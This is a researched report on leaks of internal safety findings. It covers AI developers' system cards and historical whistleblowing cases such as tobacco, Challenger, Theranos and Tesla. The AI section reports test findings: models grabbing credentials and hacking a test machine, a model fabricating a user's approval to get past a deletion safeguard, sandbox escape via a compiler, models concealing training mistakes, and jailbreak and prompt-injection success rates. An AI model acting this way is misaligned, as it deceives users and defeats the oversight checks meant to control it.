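# Unauthorised disclosure of internal AI safety test results: past cases, how often it happens, and what keeps findings confidential

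## What internal safety test results are and how they reach the public

Companies that develop artificial intelligence test their models for danger and publish some of what they find. An internal safety test result is what a developer, or someone working for it, finds when checking whether a product is dangerous, before any decision to publish. Releasing that result without the owner's permission is an unauthorised disclosure, or leak. Older industries, including tobacco, had such leaks decades before AI companies did.

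Leaks matter because a developer usually knows far more about a new model than anyone outside, so a leak may be the only way the public learns of a problem the developer has kept quiet. It is much less clear whether the public can count on such leaks. That depends on how often insiders disclose findings, and on the contracts, laws, incentives and publishing habits that hold them back.

### What developers test for

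Much of the testing concerns dangerous capabilities, meaning the worst things a model could help somebody do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model that the American developer offers with stricter and looser safeguards, gives a detailed example. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then scored that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. They generally worked with a version without safeguards, since the aim was to measure everything the model can do, including things it would normally refuse. Anthropic also ran automated tests, and on two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. Overall, the company judged that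 the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly judged that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

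Developers also look for misbehaviour by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic gave its models a login screen but no password. Every Claude model then on sale tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every trial, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks of the test machine in about a fifth of trials. Some evidence comes from monitoring staff's use of a model at work. In one case, the system required a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

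Other results concern failures of safeguards. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file to hijack an agent. The security firm Gray Swan built an automated attacker for Anthropic and gave it 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, or 12.80% once Anthropic switched on extra detectors. However, the system had passed about 64% of the requests to an older model for safety reasons, and all the successful attacks came through that model. A leak of only the 57% figure would lead readers to blame Fable 5.1 for the older model's failures.

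### Who sees the results, and what a system card contains

Anthropic's own staff ran most of these evaluations and discussed the findings in internal chat channels. Outsiders also saw results, including Gray Swan, the panels of weapons experts, and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. At OpenAI, too, outsiders sometimes find problems first. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Contractors and partner firms, who work under their own agreements, could therefore also leak findings.

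Developers usually publish such findings in a system card, a document that reports a model's capabilities and safety tests at release. A full card covers dangerous capabilities measured against the company's thresholds, resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, agent behaviour, some outside testing, and the reasons for releasing the model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, many of them devoted to ordinary benchmark scores. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, each covering all its models. Cards can change after publication. Within four weeks of release, OpenAI had logged six updates to the Astra card, including one that corrected health-test scores after the company found a misconfiguration.

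Before Astra's launch, OpenAI promised further details of its safety testing "in the model's system card at launch". Results therefore stay internal until launch unless the company announces them separately, and a model that never launches may never get a system card.

A card also includes only some of a developer's findings. To check one card's section on misbehaviour, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal chat channels and had it compare a near-final draft with what staff had been discussing. The model judged the draft accurate but had reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". For example, the draft described one incident from outside testing in detail but covered two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe those two, and that it considered neither as concerning as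 the one it had described. This is some evidence that the omissions were minor, but it comes from the company's own model and covers one section of one card, and Anthropic decided what to publish.

Most developers publish much less. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had seven experts grade nine developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The experts worked from public documents and a survey that only five of the developers answered. A low grade may therefore mean that a company ran few tests or that it did not disclose the results, and outsiders mostly cannot tell which.

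### Five routes to the public

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, tests its next model and finds that the model will tell any user who claims to be an inspector how to silence the alarms at a water plant. That finding could become public in five ways.

Larkfield could print the result in the system card. This would be authorised disclosure, in which the company itself chooses to release a result, whether in a report, a blog post or an official interview. In real cases, this can happen very quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the forthcoming Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

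Disclosure is compelled when a court, regulator, legislature or reporting law requires it. For example, a state attorney general could subpoena Larkfield's test logs and file them in open court. Compelled disclosure is still limited for AI. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws American legislatures had passed by September would not cover recent misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but an episode in which agents filled a German wiki does not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

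Larkfield's web team could upload a draft of the card to a public server a week early, and a stranger could find it. This disclosure would be accidental because nobody chose to release the draft.

Or Larkfield could publish nothing, and a graduate student could try the inspector trick after launch and write it up. This is outside discovery, in which a victim, researcher or rival finds the same fact without inside help. The public would then know about the flaw but not that Larkfield had found it first, which may be the more damaging fact.

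Finally, a Larkfield tester who fears that the launch will go ahead with the flaw unfixed could send the results to a reporter. This would be unauthorised disclosure because the company did not permit it, but it would not necessarily be illegal. Whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger, often act without their employer's permission. The law may still protect them, but it covers only some reports to some recipients.

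### Why press reports blur the routes

A newspaper has a scoop when it gets a story first, whether or not the source was authorised to share the information. The reporter may have interviewed an official whom the company put forward, read a document that an employee copied, or talked to staff who would not give their names. Anonymous sources are not always leakers, since press offices also brief reporters on condition of anonymity.

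Conversely, an official interview can make a leak look like an official disclosure. A reporter with an inside tip will normally ask the company for comment before publishing. The company may then confirm the story and offer a spokesperson, so the article quotes a named official and perhaps never mentions the tip. OpenAI's shelving of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 is a borderline case. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and the company's safety chief spoke to the paper on the record, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). When other outlets rewrite such a story, they often drop the first article's careful wording about sources.

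Whether a disclosure counts as a leak depends on who first released the information and whether the company had allowed it. Published accounts often don't make this clear, and it seems better to record those cases as unknown than to count every scoop as a leak.

### Four kinds of content

People also use "leaked safety findings" for things that are not findings, such as incident reports. A test result is the outcome of a check somebody set up on purpose, such as the 0.87 on a virology task. An incident report describes something that happened, whether or not anyone was looking for it.

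A single document can report both test results and incidents. In its card, Anthropic described an evaluation in which a partner confined Fable 5.1 to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) but let it send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have had access to. Although this happened during a test, it was an incident because the partner had left the gap in the sandbox by mistake.

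The word "incident" has no fixed meaning, which makes counting harder. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes that event as an AI incident because the harm was real and the AI played a pivotal role in it. The sandbox episode harmed nobody, so it would not meet those criteria. Developers use the word more loosely. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that one of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September involved models trying to conceal mistakes during training.

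An internal policy is a rule about how the company conducts itself. OpenAI, for instance, now lets any employee flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, and it aims to publish the cases it marks "ready for disclosure" within six business days. OpenAI announced this rule itself, but if an employee had leaked it, the public would have learned how the company operates without learning how any model behaves.

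An employee's opinion about risk is another separate category. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team (which works on getting models to behave as people intend), told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at maximum speed. Chen spoke with the company's approval, but a departing colleague might write the same sentence in a resignation letter. Readers can't tell whether either statement rests on unpublished test results or on general unease, so counting resignation letters as leaked findings will overstate the number of leaks.

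### Why the question needs a denominator

The base rate of leaks is the number of findings that leak divided by the number that could have leaked. A list of known leaks supplies only the numerator. There are at least three reasonable choices for the denominator, and they give very different answers. Suppose that Larkfield's testers make 1,000 findings in a year, of which 40 are serious. Thirty of the serious findings come out by some route other than a leak, and employees leak two of the remaining ten.

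| Denominator | Larkfield's count | Share that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Findings made | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Serious findings made | 40 | 5% |
| Serious findings not otherwise published | 10 | 20% |

All three percentages describe the same two leaks. A security manager who worries about confidentiality in general might care about the 0.2%. Someone who wants to know whether leaks make up for a company's silence needs the 20%, because the other 30 serious findings became public without a leak. The numerator must also come from the same set of findings as the denominator, so if an employee leaks a result a week before the company publishes it, that result counts in neither part of the 20% calculation.

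These counts are hard to obtain for real companies, and it is unclear what should count as one finding. In one of OpenAI's six incidents, a model wrote jailbreak-like instructions into its own working summaries. The company identified 27 affected summaries, which could be counted as one finding or 27. Seriousness is also a matter of judgement, usually the developer's. Anthropic, for example, rated the sandbox episode low in severity.

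Anthropic also wrote that "many minor incidents arise in the evaluation of any frontier model". If so, there are many findings and most are trivial, so a leak rate based on all of them will be close to zero no matter how many serious ones leak. The number of serious findings not otherwise published is the most useful of the three counts, but also the hardest to get, because nobody has released those findings. Outsiders can estimate it only where something later made the full record public, as lawsuits have sometimes done in older industries.

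## Safety findings that came out in older industries

Lawsuits, inspections and official inquiries have opened the internal records of several older industries, so outsiders can now see what insiders had found, and when. In four of the best-known cases, somebody passed on internal information without permission: the tobacco papers of the 1990s, the warnings about the space shuttle Challenger, the blood tests of the start-up Theranos, and Tesla's customer complaints. In three others, about the industrial chemicals PFAS, Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX, the facts came out mostly through courts, outside testers and Congress.

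### The Brown & Williamson papers

In 1965 a scientist at the large American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson reported that animal tests had found tobacco smoke to be "weakly carcinogenic". The scientist thought this could matter because the industry, which publicly denied any link between smoking and cancer, had done the research itself. In 1963 the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive and the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) described both documents.

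Yeaman's memo gives a lawyer's conclusion, not a test result, but the company also had research on nicotine. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (in the American medical journal *JAMA*, 1995), a study of the papers, found that staff at the company and its British parent had researched and commented on nicotine's effects on the body from 1962 to 1984. Scientists, lawyers and some executives therefore knew that nicotine was addictive, but in April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson's, still told Congress that they believed it was not.

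In 1988, when smokers were suing, a tobacco company's law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired Merrell Williams to sort through the company's papers and mark the sensitive ones. Williams, a paralegal earning $9 an hour, therefore had the job of finding the most damaging documents. Over four years he carried out thousands of pages in the lining of his overcoat, under his waistband and inside an old weight-loss corset, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). The company said he had signed two agreements never to disclose clients' documents.

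Williams took longer to find somebody to use the papers. He failed to interest an investigative reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor. The firm laid him off in 1992, and he then had heart surgery, which he blamed on smoking and the stress of the job. His lawyer demanded a settlement from the company, reportedly $2.5 million. The company and the law firm instead went to court and won an order requiring him to return the documents and barring him from discussing them, even with his own lawyer.

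Copies survived, however. Williams found Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who had grown rich on asbestos cases. Scruggs and the state's attorney general, Mike Moore, flew the papers to Washington and gave them to Henry Waxman, the congressman whose subcommittee had just questioned the tobacco executives. The New York Times published its first story on them on 7 May 1994, according to a timeline by the American broadcaster PBS. Five days later, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of the documents from a sender who used the name "Mr Butts". Brown & Williamson sued to remove the papers from the university's library, but the courts let the university release them, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

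Nobody prosecuted Williams, and the company dropped its lawsuits against him. He also profited from the leak. Scruggs bought him a house and a 30-foot sailboat, paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year, and reportedly funded a $1.5 million settlement. Former colleagues called him a conniving opportunist in sworn statements for the company. His motives seem to have been mixed, but they don't affect whether the documents were genuine.

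Cummings and Pollay, in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*, credit the leaked papers with helping later litigants obtain more documents. They add that President Clinton said published summaries had influenced his decision to propose regulating nicotine as a drug. The Supreme Court blocked that plan in 2000, and Congress gave regulators the power in 2009. In 1998 the major companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion. Settlements also required the industry to release about 33 million pages. Williams leaked a few thousand pages, equal to roughly one in ten thousand of that total. This is not a leak rate, because few of the 33 million pages are safety findings, but it gives an idea of how much less a leaker can take than a court can order released.

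The leak revealed less about the dangers of smoking than its fame suggests, because the US Surgeon General had already linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964 and declared nicotine addictive in 1988, both times on the basis of outside research. The papers did prove that the company had known of these dangers, which mattered a great deal in court. In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a smoker who had sued Brown & Williamson, and one juror said the documents had affected the decision.

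### The interview that CBS held back

Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson from 1989 until March 1993, earning more than $300,000 a year. In 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (CBS, 1996), he said he had asked the company to stop putting coumarin, a sweet flavouring, in pipe tobacco after independent researchers presented evidence that it caused cancer. By his account, the chief executive refused because removing it would hurt sales, and later fired him. Brown & Williamson called his allegations false.

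After firing Wigand, the company accused him of breaching his confidentiality agreement by discussing his severance package. It sued him and cut off his severance pay and his family's health benefits, which one of his daughters needed for daily care. It restored the benefits only after he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement.

Wigand recorded the interview in August 1995. That November CBS's general counsel, Ellen Oran Kaden, had the programme drop the story while its producer was still checking it, according to the American Journalism Review. Kaden feared a claim of "tortious interference", the legal wrong of causing someone to break a contract with a third party. Under such a claim, CBS could owe Brown & Williamson billions of dollars even if everything Wigand said was true. The network's owners were also selling it to Westinghouse, and some staff thought the sale had made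 the lawyers more cautious, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'60 Minutes' Will Present Withheld Tobacco Interview* (1996).

CBS aired the full interview only after a second leak. In late November, Wigand gave a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco companies. A Kentucky judge had ordered him not to discuss confidential matters, but a Mississippi judge allowed the questioning. The deposition was under seal, but the Wall Street Journal obtained it and published it on 26 January 1996. CBS broadcast the interview nine days later. Once the allegations were in print, Brown & Williamson would have had more trouble proving that the broadcast had harmed it.

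Wigand suffered much more than Williams. The company sued him for theft, fraud and breach of contract, and hired investigators to look into his life and a publicist to place damaging stories about him. Anonymous callers threatened his children, and his marriage ended. The company dropped its lawsuit only as part of the industry's settlement talks in 1997. A New York appeals court refused to give the company notes and unused footage from CBS's *60 Minutes* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Quashing of '60 Minutes' tobacco subpoenas upheld*, 1996).

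### The O-ring warnings before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint worked badly in the cold.

Engineers had known for years that the space shuttle's booster joints were weak before a joint failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that tests early in the programme had pointed to a serious flaw in the joint, but Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not accept what the tests implied. In December 1982 NASA classed the O-rings that sealed the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle and that there was no backup. In July 1985, after engineers found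 that gas had eroded a second, reserve ring on an earlier flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, waived the constraint six times in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

That same July, Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst, wrote a memo warning that the seals might fail catastrophically. About a week later Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, sent his vice president for engineering a memo on the erosion. The Online Ethics Center has since published Boisjoly's memo. The day before the launch, Boisjoly and other engineers argued against flying. Thiokol at first recommended not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast for launch time was about 26. The company's managers then reversed the recommendation, and a NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided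 not to take the matter to the next level of management.

The unauthorised disclosure came after the accident, when the New York Times reported on Cook's memo on 9 February. Cook later said he had supplied it himself. The commission questioned him in public two days after the report and heard Boisjoly on 25 February. Boisjoly was giving evidence to an official inquiry, so his testimony was closer to compelled disclosure than to a leak, though it took courage and is often described as whistleblowing. He and his colleague Allan McDonald later complained that Thiokol had moved them to lesser work for testifying. NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint.

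The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. Nobody took the warnings outside NASA and Thiokol before the launch, when that might have saved the crew. By the time Cook's memo reached the press, a presidential commission was already looking for the cause and would probably have found the memo within weeks. The leak therefore seems to have made the inquiry faster and more public without changing much of what it found.

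### Theranos's quality checks

Theranos, a Californian start-up, sold blood tests that it ran on its own small machines. Laboratories check such machines by testing samples whose correct results they already know, and they are supposed to stop using a machine that keeps failing. Fortune (2016), citing a federal inspection, reported that 29% of the checks on Theranos's machines in October 2014 fell outside the company's own acceptable range, and that the company kept using the machines.

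Junior staff at Theranos had noticed the problems much earlier. Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather sat on the company's board, emailed its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, on 11 April 2014 to complain that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed checks. The reply was "withering", according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting in KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016). Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, kept spreadsheets of the problems. She told federal agents that managers had ordered staff to throw out data points so that the machines would pass, according to BNN Bloomberg. At Holmes's fraud trial, she put the failure rate for thyroid tests at more than 50%, as MassDevice, a trade news site, reported. Her figures are weaker evidence than the inspectors' because she was a prosecution witness describing what she had seen, but they support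 the same conclusion.

Shultz and Cheung left in 2014. According to the laboratory news site Dark Daily (2022), Shultz complained to both regulators and the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper published its first article in October 2015, about eighteen months after the email to Holmes. Its reporter, John Carreyrou, has said that he could not have broken the story without Shultz, Cheung and Adam Rosendorff, a former director of the Theranos laboratory. Dark Daily reports that he called Shultz and Cheung "corroborating sources". Three former employees whose accounts match are much harder for a company to dismiss than a single disgruntled one.

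Federal inspectors then found that, over six months, 81 patients had received results from one type of blood test without adequate quality control, according to Groden (2016), in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*. This finding also came out early, because the Wall Street Journal learned the inspection report's contents before the government released it.

Theranos's lawyers pursued Shultz, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees, the Journal reported in 2016. The company withdrew two years of results from its own machines and closed in 2018. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but not patients. Regulators and prosecutors did most of the damage to the company after former employees told them and the press what to investigate.

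### The Tesla files

The Tesla material was mainly incident reports, not test results. Lukasz Krupski, a Tesla service technician in Norway, gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt about 100 gigabytes of internal data. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Files*, it included about 2,400 complaints of cars accelerating by themselves, 1,500 complaints about brakes, and reports of about 1,000 crashes connected with driver assistance systems such as Autopilot. The complaints ran from 2015 to March 2022. A German research institute checked the files and found no sign of forgery. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, says a 2018 presentation in the files shows that Tesla had known for years how serious the complaints were.

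A driver's complaint does not establish that the car was at fault, because drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal. The files are therefore better evidence of the complaints Tesla received and counted than of defects in its cars.

Before Krupski went to the newspaper, he and a well-known critic of Tesla sent reports to the US road safety and securities regulators in November 2021. Tesla dismissed him the next month. Handelsblatt published on 26 May 2023, after working on the data for six months, according to *Lukasz Krupski*, a page by Blueprint for Free Speech, which campaigned for him.

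Tesla identified the source after the newspaper asked it for comment. It went to court, and on 1 June Norwegian police searched Krupski's home and took nearly all his electronic devices. An injunction barred him from sharing the data with anyone, including regulators. A Norwegian court lifted it in July 2024 and recognised him as a whistleblower, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *Norwegian court recognises Lukasz Krupski as a whistleblower* (2024) reports. According to Carscoops, a car news site, he sought €250,000 in damages in a later case and won just over €10,000, while Tesla had to pay about €170,000 in legal fees. AIWI reports that he is still out of work.

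Krupski's leak may have strengthened the regulator's case against Tesla, but nobody outside the agency can tell by how much. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million American cars to update Autopilot, while disagreeing with the regulator's analysis. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Tesla recall vindicates whistleblower Lukasz Krupski* treats the recall as a result of his disclosures. But the investigation that led to the recall began in August 2021, three months before Krupski wrote to the regulator, which has declined to discuss any dealings with him, according to the Oman Observer's *Man vs. Musk*.

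### Three cases where leaks played little part

PFAS are synthetic chemicals used in non-stick pans, food packaging and firefighting foam. They barely break down, so they build up in water and in people. The two big American producers, DuPont and 3M, tested them for decades. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal documents from the two companies with the published science. A DuPont toxicologist found in 1961 that the materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses. By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found that C8 (PFOA) was highly toxic when inhaled. In 1979 two dogs died after swallowing a single dose of a closely related compound.

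The companies then collected evidence from people. Around 1980 DuPont recorded eight pregnancies among workers exposed to C8. Two of the babies had eye or facial defects, and a third had C8 in its umbilical-cord blood. Eight births are far too few to prove a cause, although 3M had seen eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont moved women away from the chemical, but told its staff that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company.

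American law already required chemical makers to report evidence of a substantial risk immediately. In *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*, Nakayama (2005) told the appeals board of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DuPont had the human data by 15 June 1981 and that the agency first learned of them on 6 March 2001. The EPA got the data from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, who had obtained them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The EPA calculated a theoretical maximum fine of $183.8 million for this alleged failure to report alone. It settled that and seven other alleged violations for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for environmental projects, partly because it was unsure of winning in court. DuPont admitted no liability and said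 it had read the reporting rules differently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

Bilott was an outsider, so DuPont had no leaker to punish. A later settlement paid for a panel of scientists that linked PFOA to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other diseases. More than 3,500 people eventually received $670.7 million in total. Gaber and colleagues say the companies' main strategy was to suppress unfavourable research. Their documents are good evidence that suppression happened, but they are a small set collected by a plaintiff's lawyer. A complete archive might also contain studies that found no harm, or show that more results went to regulators. 3M did publish a study in 1980 that reported the chemicals in its workers' blood.

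Outsiders uncovered Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests. From 2006 its engineers designed software that recognised when a car was being tested and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The researchers published their results in May 2014 without knowing why the emissions were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, until Californian and federal regulators refused to approve its next models.

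An insider did play a part near the end of the Volkswagen case. According to the statement of facts that the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, an employee told Californian officials at a meeting in August 2015 that the cars treated emissions differently on a test stand and on the road. The employee did so against supervisors' instructions, which made this an unauthorised disclosure, but outside tests had already led regulators to question the cars' emissions. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception about two weeks later, and the EPA made it public on 18 September. The company paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and the European Union has since made road tests part of approving new cars.

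Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee. In November 2016, Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, messaged a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

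Boeing gave Forkner's messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, between the two crashes, but Congress and the aviation regulators, who had the power to ground the aircraft, did not receive them until October. Prosecutors later charged Forkner with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell regulators more about such systems.

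### How long the public waited

The length of each delay depends on which internal finding it is measured from. The table below uses the earliest firmly dated document or event that clearly described the danger or, for Volkswagen, the deception.

| Case | Known inside | Known outside | Delay | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | July 1963 | May 1994 | 31 years | Leak to Congress and the press |
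| Challenger | December 1982 | February 1986 | 3 years | Official inquiry, with a leaked memo |
| Theranos | April 2014 | October 2015 | 1.5 years | Former staff to the press and regulators |
| Tesla | 2018 | May 2023 | About 5 years | Leak to the press |
| PFAS (birth data) | June 1981 | March 2001 | 20 years | Court discovery |
| Volkswagen | 2006 | September 2015 | 9 years | Outside road tests |
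| Boeing 737 MAX | November 2016 | October 2019 | 3 years | Handed to Congress |

Other starting points would change several of these figures. Counting from the 1961 rat study would double the PFAS delay to 40 years, and counting from the 2012 simulator session would more than double Boeing's. The PFAS delay ends when the regulator found out, and most of the public learned later. The 31 years for tobacco measure how long the company's knowledge stayed secret, although the public learned of the danger itself much sooner.

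The median delay was about four years in the four cases with a leak and nine years in the other three. This difference is weak evidence that leaks shorten the delay, because there are only seven cases and slightly different analytical choices would shrink or eliminate it. In the Challenger case, the accident determined the timing and the leak hardly affected it.

A leak needs somebody who both sees the finding and is willing to pass it on, and a company can go for decades without employing such a person. Brown & Williamson's memo was about 25 years old when Williams started work, and he needed another six years to collect the papers and get them published. At Theranos, the people who ran the tests objected within months. Even when somebody is willing, a reporter or a lawyer has to take the material. Williams struggled to find one, and the network that taped Wigand's interview held it for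 nearly six months before airing it.

Most of the insiders also raised their concerns within their own organisation first. Wigand wrote to his chief executive, Shultz emailed Holmes, and Cook and Boisjoly wrote memos to their superiors. Williams is the exception, perhaps because a paralegal at an outside law firm had nobody obvious to tell. In every case with a leak, evidence beyond the leaker's word later supported the main claim. It came from documents released by court order, a government inspection, a presidential commission or a forensic check of the files.

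### What famous cases leave out

These cases show that a company can keep serious findings secret for thirty years, that a reporting law can fail for twenty, and that one junior employee can expose either. One well-documented case is enough to prove each point. However many cases are collected, though, they cannot show how often findings leak, because they do not include the findings that never came out.

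The missing findings also make the average delay look shorter than it is. If a hundred companies each hid one finding in the same year, and each finding had a 5% chance of coming out in any given year, the average delay would be 20 years. But an observer who looked after ten years would see only the 40 or so findings that had come out by then, with an average delay of about five years. This matters most for recent cases such as Theranos and Tesla, because a finding from 2014 that will take 30 years to come out cannot be in any table yet.

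Older cases are also more likely to be remembered if they had dramatic consequences. People remember Challenger because seven astronauts died on live television, and the tobacco papers because settlements worth hundreds of billions of dollars followed. Few people today would know about a leaked test result that led to a quiet repair or that newspapers ignored. The famous cases therefore probably make hidden findings look more harmful, and leaks more effective, than they usually are. They may also overstate the punishment sources face, since a company's campaign against a source makes a better story. Since those cases, many countries have passed or strengthened laws protecting whistleblowers.

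Deliberately compiled collections of cases have the same problem. AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22, six of them with named whistleblowers. Some change at the company followed in all six, but nobody can tell whether that is typical without knowing what happened in the cases AIWI left out and to the people whose warnings never became a case.

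## Leaks from technology and AI companies up to mid-2026

Courts and inspectors opened company records in the older industries, but nobody has yet done this for most technology companies. When something leaks, readers usually have only the leaked material, or a reporter's summary of it, and the company's reply. Facebook is a partial exception because it published some of the leaked research itself.

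### Facebook's research on Instagram and teenagers

Frances Haugen joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019 and left in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, according to *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare* (Morris, 2021). She gave them to Congress, and the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories about the company's internal documents that September. She also told the US securities regulator that Facebook had misled its investors, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021).

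The best-known documents concerned the effect of Instagram, which Facebook owns, on teenagers' mental health. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described five presentations that Facebook's researchers gave over 18 months. The researchers had run focus groups, diary studies and online surveys. One slide from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". According to another presentation, 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram.

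These studies measured what teenagers thought Instagram did to them. In one survey, 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers reported which problems they had experienced in the past month, such as loneliness or feeling unattractive, and whether any had started on Instagram. The focus groups involved 40 teenagers who were already struggling with body image, low mood or something similar. This research can't establish that Instagram caused the problems, because the survey included no teenagers who didn't use Instagram, and an unhappy person may blame whatever they spend the most time on.

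Twelve days after the Journal's story, Facebook's head of research objected in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that "one in three" applied only to girls who had said they had body image issues. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues on the slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

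In notes on the slides, Facebook made a similar objection to the figures on suicidal thoughts. The researchers had left out teenagers who said that none of their problems had started on Instagram, and this alone roughly doubled the percentages. Facebook wrote that about 1% of everyone surveyed, or 16 respondents, had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram.

The objection about suicidal thoughts is sound, because the Journal implied that the 6% and 13% described all teenagers with such thoughts, and they don't. But the mistake was in Facebook's own slide. The objection about body image is weaker, because the Journal said that the slide summarised research on girls "who experience the issues", and the sweeping phrase about one in three teenage girls came from Facebook's researchers. The Journal also reported the researchers' warnings that some samples were small and that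 it was unclear what caused what.

Neither objection explains why Facebook had withheld the research from people who asked for it. In March 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health. In August two senators asked for the company's internal studies. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of them and said it kept such research confidential to encourage "frank and open dialogue". Two weeks after the Journal's story, Facebook gave Congress the two main sets of slides and published them with its notes. The leak therefore led to an authorised disclosure, and readers could check both the newspaper's and the company's accounts against the slides.

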